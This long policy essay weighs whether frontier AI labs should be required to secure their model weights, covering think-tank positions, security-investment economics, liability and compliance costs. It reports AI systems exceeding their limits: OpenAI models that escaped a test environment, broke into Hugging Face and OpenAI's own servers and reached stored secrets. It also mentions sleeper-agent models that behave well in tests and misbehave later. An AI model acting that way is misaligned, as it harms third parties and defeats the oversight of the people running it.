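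In its comments on a 2024 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, ICLE draws a more practical lesson from regulators' ignorance. It recommends "regulation as a discovery process," an idea from Geoffrey Manne and Gus Hurwitz. Under this approach, regulators would assume that they may be asking the wrong questions, run limited experiments, and use the results to revise both the rules and the information they collect. A detailed binding standard would fit this approach poorly, but a requirement to report security practices could fit it if officials learned from the reports.

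Thierer also objects to fixed rules, which he says governments often leave unchanged for years. He prefers NIST's voluntary frameworks, which the agency releases in numbered versions, like software. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 describes the results an organization should achieve and lets it decide how. In 2025 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer also quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful," because people with resources get through it and others don't.

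Schuett and colleagues, who favor regulation, agree that detailed rules go out of date quickly. But the R Street Institute accepts checklists, provided they are not compulsory. In March 2025 comments to the White House, its cybersecurity team proposed an "industry-aligned cybersecurity checklist" for open-source AI in place of licensing or certification (R Street Institute, 2025).

The think tanks also argue that existing law covers most of the harm. Chilson and Whitehair give the example of a lender who uses AI to discriminate against minorities, which is illegal whatever software the lender uses. NetChoice, a technology trade association rather than a think tank, makes the same argument about theft. It praised members of a congressional task force for recognizing that cyber theft is already a crime and that law enforcement therefore needs resources rather than new laws.

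But laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets punish the thief and don't require the owner to improve security. Like laws against misuse, they do little to restrain a foreign intelligence service.

Finally, the think tanks want any new rule to name the harm it addresses and go no further than necessary. ICLE would prefer to regulate only observed harms. Failing that, it wants a framework limited to realistic risks and recommends a test that NTIA devised for open-weight models. Under that test, a risk counts only if it differs between open and closed models, exceeds the risk from other technologies, and comes from future models rather than those already available.

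A security mandate targets a more specific harm than a general safety license does. ICLE's first choice would still rule out a mandate for now, because no theft of a frontier lab's weights is publicly known. But if regulators wait for a theft, the lab will not be able to get its weights back. ICLE's second choice leaves more room for a mandate. In applying its test, it is useful to ask how much a thief would gain over someone who downloads the best open model.

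Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on Truth on the Market, argues that the gap between the best closed and open models may now be "measured in quarters rather than years." The evidence is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Even skeptical observers rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. If Stout is right, stealing a model already on sale would save a rival perhaps only a few months, less than it once did. A lab's unreleased models would be more valuable to steal, and Aschenbrenner would consider even a few months important.

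### What they have written about stolen weights

The closest thing to a direct debate about weight security concerned the NIST draft that ICLE discussed, which offered voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. One of its objectives was "Manage the risk of model theft." Dean Ball, then a research fellow at Mercatus, objected in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* (2024) that this objective assumed the weights were secret, so a developer who published them would seem to have failed to meet it. Ball counted 14 example safeguards in the draft, nine of them incompatible with open-source AI and a tenth that seemed to advise against publishing weights at all.

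ICLE had the same concern. It accepted that measures against model theft "might be appropriate in some contexts" but warned that applying them to everyone could shut down many open-source projects and leave power with a few large companies. Both comments object to how widely the measures would apply, and neither disputes that a company with secret weights should guard them well. The exemption for open models that would ease Howard's worry would also largely resolve these objections.

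Some free-market groups oppose even reporting requirements, which demand much less than a binding security standard. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, based on President Biden's executive order, that would have required regular reports from AI developers. They would have had to report who possessed their model weights and what cybersecurity measures protected them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the department to withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would add red tape and misuse the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, because AI was not an emergency. The foundation also warned that reporting would put proprietary information at risk. This is partly a security argument, since spies would also be interested in government files describing every lab's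 defenses. A narrower report or stricter handling might address that risk.

R Street's position is harder to classify. Its cybersecurity team welcomed the end of Biden's order but said strong AI security supports American success rather than slowing it. In the same comments, the team asked for a federal privacy law with data-security requirements. It wrote that existing requirements cover only certain sectors, so "some holders of sensitive data likely safeguard it inadequately," and that China wants to steal that data.

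This is an argument for a security mandate on a different asset, personal data. R Street could reply that personal data belongs to customers, who suffer when a company loses it, while model weights belong to the lab, which has its own reasons to protect them. That reply assumes the lab would bear most of the harm from a theft, which advocates of mandates dispute.

### Who says that labs will protect themselves

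The claim that labs' interest in protecting their own weights makes regulation unnecessary is hard to find in the think tanks' own writing, and critics state it more plainly. A War on the Rocks (2025) article favoring stronger security says advocates of light-touch regulation think firms "already have strong incentives to act responsibly." It attributes this view to labs and their lobbyists, "innovation-focused policymakers, and some conservatives."

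Winter and Bullock's critical survey of approaches to regulation, in *Radical Optionality*, places Thierer under the heading "Let the Market Handle It." The heading only partly fits him, because his 2024 filing gives federal agencies a role in developing the voluntary standards it relies on and keeps the law as a backstop.

Chilson and Whitehair come closer to the general claim. They write that companies in competitive markets work hard on quality and reputation because they fail if they don't satisfy their customers. But they are discussing how markets manage the risks of AI products, and their argument depends on customers. Customers can tell when a model gives bad answers, but they usually can't tell when a spy has copied it, because the original still works as before.

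Stout applies this argument to lab security most clearly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A day later, the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Writing after both events, Stout argued that a lab can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. "Stronger laboratories, tighter APIs, and better security monitoring will move faster than legislation," he wrote. An API is the channel through which customers' software uses a model.

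Even this argument does not claim that self-interest is enough. Stout was comparing better security with a ban on open models, not with a duty to protect weights, and most of his argument concerns customers' access. He also didn't think the labs were doing well, and wrote that they should show they can contain their own AI agents before asking the government to restrict other people's models. He warned that protecting labs from open competitors while tolerating weak security would reduce their incentive to fix it and "leave the public bearing the remaining risk."

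Stout describes companies that provide access to models as possible "least-cost avoiders," the parties that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In ICLE's comments to NIST, the same idea is a reason to hold such a party liable when it fails to take reasonable care. So the fact that labs are best placed to secure their models could equally support leaving them alone or making them liable for carelessness.

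None of these authors says outright that a lab's own interest in protecting its weights makes a security mandate unnecessary. Their general trust in markets suggests this view, but whether labs' incentives are strong enough is a separate economic question.

### What they want government to do

The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, praised the AI framework that the Trump administration sent to Congress in March 2026 as "essentially the blueprint" that free-market advocates had promoted for years. The framework opposed a new federal body to make rules for AI, left oversight to existing agencies, and endorsed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.

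R Street offers the most detail on security. In its *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, Wong (2025) asks NIST, NTIA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to write voluntary guidelines, with extra precautions for uses such as managing the power grid. Wong also wants Congress to fund partnerships to check the safety and reliability of open models, and to consider tax incentives for start-ups that do such checks. The partnerships could follow the example of cybersecurity programs at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

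In its comments to the White House, R Street also proposes more federal support for research on AI-based cyber defense. It suggests that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly to deter adversaries. The second proposal is one of the few aimed directly at foreign states, and it is close to the deterrence strategy favored by the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted. Thierer also cites standards for sharing information as one of the voluntary efforts already under way, but he doesn't explain how an intelligence agency would warn a lab about a particular threat.

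These think tanks prefer to address crimes and misuse through enforcement after the fact. Chilson and Whitehair would punish the person who misuses a model, whether the model is open or closed. Stout would police access to models, monitor the physical infrastructure behind AI, and handle complaints about cheap Chinese models under ordinary trade law.

Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, defended existing voluntary arrangements in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). These include NIST's guidelines and agreements under which most frontier companies let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Such tests can give early warning of a dangerous ability, but they are less relevant to theft, because a model can pass them while its weights are on a badly protected server.

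The program as a whole would do more to help people who defend themselves with AI or use open models than to secure a frontier lab's weights. A lab that ignored the voluntary guidelines would face no penalty.

### Where the think tanks disagree

Libertarian and free-market think tanks largely agree that Congress should override, or preempt, state AI laws, but they differ on what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) wanted Congress to consider preempting sweeping state laws, rely on existing regulation, and create no "Department of AI." Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) called for a clear federal baseline instead of 50 competing regimes. Londoño's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) argued that a federal framework must be a single statute that preempts state law.

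States have gone further than Congress on lab security. A federal preemption law with no security provision could, depending on its wording, cancel California's disclosure requirement.

They disagree more sharply about legal liability. Wong proposes that Congress protect developers of lower-risk open-source models from lawsuits over other people's misuse. ICLE would rather let courts decide case by case how much care a developer owed, given how much control it had and what it could have foreseen. It opposes making all developers of general-purpose models liable in advance, but its approach could allow a suit against a lab that carelessly let a dangerous model escape, which a broad enough liability shield would prevent.

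Free-market advocates differ on voluntary guidelines. R Street treats them as the main alternative to regulation, while ICLE and Ball criticized a NIST draft even though following it would have been voluntary. One possible reason for the criticism is that courts and customers may come to treat such guidance as the standard of reasonable care. ICLE also read the draft as recommending broad liability for developers.

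Stout would abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and calls the chip limits "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese firms to replace American suppliers. R Street's cybersecurity team wants the United States to explore restricting foreign models such as DeepSeek's and to keep critical AI components away from adversaries.

People in this camp no longer all support open models. Ball wrote in 2024 that open-source AI was probably here to stay, and that this was largely for the best. He later advised the White House on AI and then joined OpenAI. By July 2026, according to Stout, he was calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. Stout replied that Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and still became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. He added that banning open models would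 give a few American companies a legally protected market and invite regulatory capture.

### Criticism of the Trump administration

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that secrecy is hopeless, while Stout urges the government and the labs to "harden the laboratories." The think tanks are also less aligned with President Trump than the two investors, who endorsed him. R Street welcomed Trump's early deregulation, but Cato and ICLE's blog attacked several of his later interventions.

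In May 2026 Londoño accused the administration of panicking over new models that could find and exploit software flaws. Some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug," two months after the White House had proposed light-touch regulation. Londoño argued that a government that abandons its policy whenever the technology improves doesn't really have one. Stout objected when the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over distillation. He wrote that the alleged misconduct was fraudulent access to Anthropic's model and the use of restricted chips, so it gave no reason to restrict open weights.

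The sharpest criticism followed a dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States, and Anthropic shut the models down because it couldn't enforce the order any other way. Fable was unavailable for weeks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that this informal system might be worse than licensing by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Londoño opposes licensing too, but thinks a licensing agency would at least have to explain its decisions publicly, hear appeals and answer to Congress.

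Londoño proposed a new law that would set clear criteria, apply only to significant risks, and limit what regulators could do. Later posts took the same position. They criticized a testing framework that the White House reportedly would not publish, called a voluntary accord with AI companies in many ways a positive step, and urged the new Congress to pass light-touch legislation. Londoño has not proposed a duty to guard model weights in any of these pieces. But a narrow duty, with a published standard and a right of appeal, would come closer to meeting Cato's conditions than an export order that surprised the industry.

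## Whether firms' own interest buys enough security

Free-market writers trust companies to protect their own property, and a frontier lab's weights are very valuable. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a lab whose model was stolen might have to compete with cheap copies of it. The economic argument for leaving labs alone is that a firm spends on security until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of its own expected loss, since spending less or more would leave it worse off.

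The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. But the firm counts only its own losses, and only those it knows about.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland's business school, worked out the standard version of this argument in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They modeled a firm with one set of information to protect. If the firm spends nothing more on security, its expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the money the firm would then lose. Spending on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm does best by spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

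How much the firm should spend depends on how quickly the money reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for this. In both, the best amount never exceeded 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and in most cases it was far lower. The expected loss is usually much smaller than the value of the information. If a theft would cost a lab $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million and the lab should spend no more than $37 million.

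The professors' own business school, Maryland Smith (2026), still offers the 37 percent figure to executives as a practical benchmark, but it isn't a general law. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found formulas that meet all the original assumptions and justify spending up to half of the expected loss. Dropping one minor technical assumption brings the share close to 100 percent. These formulas suit threats that a firm can almost eliminate by spending enough. If $90 million buys complete safety from an expected loss of $100 million, and every smaller sum buys proportionally less, a sensible firm spends the whole $90 million.

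*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians later extended the 37 percent limit to many other formulas. But Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of the original families of formulas matched a real threat. The limit is therefore a poor guide to what a lab should spend to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### An illustrative example

The model is more useful for showing what happens when a firm bears only part of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a theft is 0.5/(1 + 0.01z), where z is the lab's security spending in millions of dollars. A lab that spends nothing has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights, and a lab that spends $100 million has a 25 percent chance. The formula belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families.

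Suppose also that a theft would do $10 billion of damage, of which the lab would bear $1 billion. The lab wants to minimize its spending plus its own expected loss. If it takes into account a loss of L million dollars, the best spending is 100 × (√(0.005L) − 1) million dollars.

| Loss the lab takes into account | Lab's best spending | Remaining chance of theft | Total cost to everyone (spending plus expected damage) |
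|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $124 million | 22% | $2.36 billion |
| $5 billion | $400 million | 10% | $1.40 billion |
| $10 billion | $607 million | 7% | $1.31 billion |

A lab that considers only its own interest spends $124 million on security, about a fifth of what would be best for everyone, and leaves three times the risk that the larger amount would. Spending less is rational for the lab because it can leave out $9 billion of damage that it won't have to pay for.

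In the middle row, a lab that bears half of the damage still spends a third less than the ideal, but the total cost is only about $90 million above the minimum. Most of the benefit comes from raising the lab's share from very low to moderate, so a law could do a lot of good without making labs pay for all of the damage.

Opponents of mandates can fairly argue that a breach alone doesn't prove a lab spent too little, since even the ideal policy leaves a 7 percent chance of theft. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb cited a survey in which 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach within a year, and took it as a sign that many firms were underinvesting. Under their own model, that conclusion doesn't follow unless we also know what better protection would have cost.

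In their other family of formulas, some information is so exposed that protecting it isn't worth the money, a result that may matter more for espionage. Suppose the chance of theft is v raised to the power (1 + 0.01z), where v is the chance if the lab spends nothing and z is its security spending in millions of dollars. The lab again bears a $1 billion loss. If v is 50 percent, the lab spends about $179 million. If v is 99 percent, it spends nothing, because the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only about ten cents. A lab might therefore pay to keep criminals out but not try to stop a determined state.

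In that extreme case, a mandate might also be a waste. Even if the lab counted the full $10 billion, the first dollar it spent on security would prevent slightly less than a dollar of damage. The case for a mandate therefore requires both a large externality and defenses against states that work reasonably well for the money.

Gordon and Loeb warned that they did not intend their model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses, because people facing ruin don't judge a gamble by its average result. They also held the threat fixed, whereas spies choose their targets. A government that wants any leading American AI model will probably go to the lab that is easiest to steal from. One lab's extra spending protects its own business but may send the spies to a competitor, so the country's safety still depends on its weakest lab. This favors a common minimum standard over relying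 on the most careful companies.

### Who pays for a stolen model

No one knows what share of the harm from a stolen model a lab would bear, but it probably depends on the thief. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, describes two possibilities. Chinese companies could distill the model into smaller, cheaper ones and undercut American labs on price. The labs would bear most of that loss, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Or the Chinese military could use the model to find software flaws and attack American infrastructure. If the military kept the model to itself, the lab would lose no customers to it, and the damage would fall on people who depend on the power grid.

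Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage companies to behave safely. The externality is therefore likely to be largest when the thief is a hostile state, the case that advocates of mandates worry about most.

A lab might still suffer a good deal if the public learned that China had its best model. Congress would hold hearings, the Pentagon might cancel contracts, and employees might leave, but all of this depends on someone finding out.

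### Racing and missing information

Competition can push spending down further. Aschenbrenner describes a commons problem in which no lab wants to slow down alone. In the example, suppose each dollar a lab spends on security also loses it a dollar of business to faster rivals. A lab that bears $1 billion of the harm would then spend $58 million instead of $124 million, and the chance of theft would rise from 22 to 32 percent. The lost business is a real cost to the lab, but mostly not to the country if another American lab makes the sale. If a Chinese company makes it, the country loses too, and a mandate that binds only American labs could increase that loss.

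Labs face a trade-off between security and speed. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that better protection would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Vidhi Santosh Mehta noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, an account of a December 2026 Financial Times report, that these steps could slow the development of new models.

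Labs may also misjudge the threat because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, they don't see classified intelligence about who is planning to attack them. In the example, a lab that thinks an attack is half as likely as it really is would also spend only $58 million. This doesn't necessarily justify a mandate, because the government could tell the lab what it knows. The Cipher Brief article calls for intelligence agencies to do this through classified briefings, and for voluntary guidelines on securing unreleased models inside the United States. A legal standard would correct the same error less directly, by requiring the lab to act as if it knew the real risk.

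Theft is a harder problem when no one notices it. A lab whose weights have been copied still has them, so it may not notice a loss that would prompt it to buy better security. A security official at one leading lab reportedly dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The story was told to the Washington Times (2024) by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. As Gladstone's founders said, a spy agency has no reason to reveal what it stole. The anecdote is third-hand and the lab is unnamed, so it isn't evidence of how labs in general think. But it shows how a company could sincerely follow its own interest and still spend too little on security.

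### A 2026 model of safety incentives

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) studies how much profit-seeking companies will spend to make AI models behave safely. It doesn't deal with theft, but its mathematics is close to Gordon and Loeb's and includes competition and regulation, which theirs does not.

In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing companies. The paper's example is travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits all of the agencies, and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can then add safety training that benefits only itself. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing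 returns.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each agency gains partly at the others' expense. The developer may spend too little, because its training is valuable to every agency but it recovers only part of that value in fees. The agencies would be willing to pay for more together, but each bargains separately, so they don't.

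The shortfall can be large. Suppose a developer has half of the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and 100 of its training examples are worth only ten of an agency's own. If the agencies also do some training themselves, then by Tsoy's formulas the developer will aim for about a quarter of the training data that would be best for the industry.

Tsoy then added regulation to the model. Requiring a minimum level of safety never reduced total investment and could raise it, although a very strict requirement could drive the developer out of the market or lead the agencies not to use AI. Fines for accidents also increased investment but reduced profits. Subsidies increased both, at the taxpayer's expense. In an earlier model by other researchers, weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

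These results apply narrowly because Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks, assumed that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and treated the companies as alike. The main version of the model has one developer, so it doesn't cover races between frontier labs. Its measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

By analogy, the paper makes the self-interest argument look weaker for theft than for ordinary safety. An agency will pay for a safer chatbot because it suffers when the chatbot misbehaves, but it suffers little when a spy copies the weights. If a developer underinvests even when its own paying customers benefit, it is likely to underinvest more when the beneficiaries are strangers who pay it nothing.

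### How labs have behaved

Bengio and colleagues found that some developers have publicly committed to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

Outside assessments rate the companies' security lower than the best promises suggest. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. The article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Rosen told the newspaper on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3." In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had itself acknowledged that its security was insufficient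 against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

The self-interest argument, properly stated, predicts roughly this result. Labs have paid for protection against thieves who would mostly hurt the labs themselves, but have stopped short of protecting against those who would mostly hurt other people. But a simpler explanation fits equally well. Stopping a state is much harder, and RAND expected the strongest defenses to take years to develop. A rating at one moment can't show which explanation is right. Knowing whether labs have put off measures that were affordable and ready to use would tell us more.

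Gladstone's interviews from 2024 suggest that some labs had lax security habits. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff taking laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and the team also heard of people running experiments on AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Fixing such habits costs little and needs no new technology. Gladstone said security was "far lower" at smaller labs. Staff there and elsewhere often used the race argument to excuse weak security, saying that any delay would let China catch up.

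The interviews are more than two years old and have other weaknesses as evidence. To protect its sources, Gladstone wouldn't link any problem to a particular lab, so no company could answer a specific charge. Google DeepMind replied only that it takes security seriously, and the State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on the investigation, said the findings did not represent the government's views. Gladstone's technology chief, Edouard Harris, also claimed that American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis" but offered the newspaper no proof.

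The best-documented thefts are of research secrets and designs, taken from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and from Google by Linwei Ding. Ding's theft is hard to reconcile with confidence that self-interest leads firms to buy enough security, because Google had the money, the expertise and an obvious commercial reason to protect its chip files. But any company would find it difficult to stop a determined insider, and one case can't show that Google spent too little.

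States have also been using American models without stealing them. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic announced in late 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in a largely automated cyberattack. The hackers misused Claude through an account, so better protection of its weights would not have prevented the attack, but the incident shows that capable attackers already want what the labs have.

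In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed internal information by mistake, without being attacked. Anthropic left details of its unreleased Mythos model in a publicly accessible database, then accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI's coding product Codex briefly offered some customers a menu of unreleased models. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* stressed that the Codex error did not expose weights. Such mistakes are ordinary, even at companies that spend heavily on security. These matter mainly because both companies presumably wanted to avoid the embarrassment and still failed to.

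The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was more serious. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, a day before announcing its role, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In August, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) added that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had run code on 41 of the company's production servers. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys.

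Aalok Mehta (2026) concluded in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the episode exposed deep flaws in both frontier labs' cybersecurity and the rules governing AI. The episode was also a clear externality, because OpenAI was running the test and another company's servers took much of the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help afterward and drew a different lesson, that no company can solve AI safety "working in secret" and that defenders everywhere need access to AI.

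Outside testers then got into both leading labs within weeks of each other. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that in September the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach private code at OpenAI. In October researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that they reached meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached source code, customers' conversations or model weights.

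The Anthropic case partly supports both sides. A small team with an AI agent, far weaker than a state intelligence service, got in within half a day. But if the company's account is right, the team reached the personnel files and not the weights, which a self-interested firm would protect most.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the incidents described here has changed that, and the Financial Times report a year later described vulnerable labs but no thefts of their models. This record is only slightly reassuring. If the figures in the example are yearly, the self-interested lab runs a 22 percent risk of theft each year, yet it would still have nearly an even chance of going three years without one. The record also omits any thefts that were never discovered or made public.

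### Liability, insurance and customers

Opponents of mandates can accept most of this and still prefer other remedies. If the problem is that a lab bears too little of the harm, the law could make it bear more and let its engineers choose the defenses. ICLE's case-by-case approach to negligence would allow this. A lab that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to find the cheapest effective protection, including measures no regulator had thought of.

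Liability works well only if courts can connect the harm to the theft. Suppose, in the example, that a court would make the lab pay the other $9 billion, but victims could detect and prove only one theft in five. The lab would then expect a theft to cost it $2.8 billion. It would spend about $274 million and leave a 13 percent risk, which is much better than 22 percent but nearly double the ideal. Courts could award higher damages to make up for undetected cases, but some verdicts would then be very large.

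One in five may be optimistic for espionage, since a foreign intelligence service won't reveal which model helped it break into a power company's network. Some of the harm, such as the loss of an American lead over China, has no obvious victim who could sue. Liability also can't deter a company from risks so large that paying for the damage would bankrupt it. The largest labs could probably pay damages on the scale of the example, but a smaller lab might not.

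Insurance could add to this pressure. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) recounts the Department of Homeland Security's argument that insurers can reduce successful attacks by offering more coverage to clients that take preventive measures and by basing premiums on how well clients protect themselves. An insurer that had to pay for a theft would inspect a lab's defenses much as a fire insurer inspects a factory, and unlike a government agency, it would lose money if it mispriced the risk.

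But ordinary insurance covers the client's own losses. Unless the law makes the lab liable for harm to others, an insurer has no more reason than the lab to worry about that harm. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and they have no publicly confirmed thefts of frontier weights to learn from. Bengio and colleagues list insurance among the ways to encourage long-term spending on safety, but found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

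Customers also put pressure on labs to improve security. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a service for business customers that keeps none of their data and automatically monitors for misuse. The service suggests that labs respond when customers care about security. But these customers care first about their own data, and a lab could protect that data perfectly while leaving its model weights exposed.

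Sabotage gives customers a better reason to care about the weights. The Cipher Brief article cites research on "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless in tests and misbehave later, and warns that China could tamper with American models in this way. A bank or a defense contractor would suffer directly if its model had been altered. Strict limits on who can change the weights would also make them somewhat harder to copy, so customers who know enough to demand protection from tampering may also get the public some protection from theft.

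Better tools might improve security even if incentives stay the same. OpenAI argued after the Hugging Face break-in that AI models skilled at hacking can help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. If each dollar of security worked twice as well in the example, the self-interested lab would spend $108 million and leave a 16 percent risk, so it would be safer for less money. But attackers get the same tools, and Hacktron and Cathedral both used AI to break in. If those tools raise the starting risk, that would cancel some or all of the gain.

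Opponents can also point out that governments have a poor security record themselves. Chinese operations have breached the State Department as well as Microsoft and American telecommunications companies, and officials responded to the telecommunications breach by advising Americans to use encrypted messaging. The US government has a weak claim to know how labs should protect their weights when it couldn't protect its own diplomats' systems.

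That record counts most heavily against state custody, under which the government would guard the weights itself. It counts less against a legal standard, because the lab would still run its own defenses while the government set a minimum and checked that the lab met it. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and later served as a deputy national security adviser, knows the government's failures well. She told the Financial Times that labs had plenty of room to improve their security and should "frankly be required" to do so.

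## Whether security rules favour the largest firms

A compliance cost that is the same for every company favors large ones. Suppose a security mandate costs every frontier lab $20 million a year for audits, isolated servers and the people who run them. A company earning $500 million would pay 4 percent of its revenue, while a company earning $20 billion would pay 0.1 percent. The smaller company would have less left for research or have to charge more than its rival.

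Requiring stronger protection widens the gap between the burdens on small and large companies. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a lab that bore half the damage from a theft would choose to spend $400 million on security. A law requiring every company to spend that much would take 80 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 2 percent of the larger one's. A mandate strict enough to stop a foreign state is therefore a much more serious problem for competition than a duty to publish a report.

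Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a threshold. If the $20 million mandate applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a start-up earning $100 million pays nothing instead of a fifth of its revenue, but a company that has just passed the threshold still pays the full $20 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold | Cost with a threshold and phase-in |
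|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% | Almost 0 |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last column, a company pays two cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, up to $20 million.

Without the phase-in, a company just below the threshold has a reason not to grow. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $100 million of new revenue to earn back the $20 million. While its revenue is between $500 million and $600 million, it makes less profit than it did just below the threshold. A lab whose revenue triples every year grows through that range in about two months and would hardly notice. A company growing at 20 percent a year needs a full year, and might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival that already complies.

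Phasing in the requirements would remove this cliff in theory, but security is hard to introduce in stages, because a partly isolated network gives little protection. Lawmakers could instead give companies a year or two to comply after they cross the threshold, but their model weights would be less protected in the meantime.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best-studied comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in EU and American start-ups before and after that date. The number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the money raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect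 On EU Tech Funding*. Companies up to three years old had 19 percent fewer deals. The paper's estimate of the drop in total funding was smaller, at about 15 percent, or $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million a week in each country and technology category.

The 2018 paper covered only the first few months of the law. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used deals from 2014 to 2019 and again found fewer and smaller deals, especially for newer companies, companies that relied on data, and companies that sold to consumers. Investors had reacted much less in the two years between the law's adoption and its start, even though they knew it was coming. Similarly, if Congress passed a security mandate, a weak reaction before it took effect wouldn't show that the mandate was harmless.

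Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves $1 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap between the two regions grows by $2 million. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors less often led or solely funded European deals afterward, which is some evidence that they became warier of Europe. A lead investor evaluates the company and organizes the other investors, so a young company that loses one may lose that help as well as the money.

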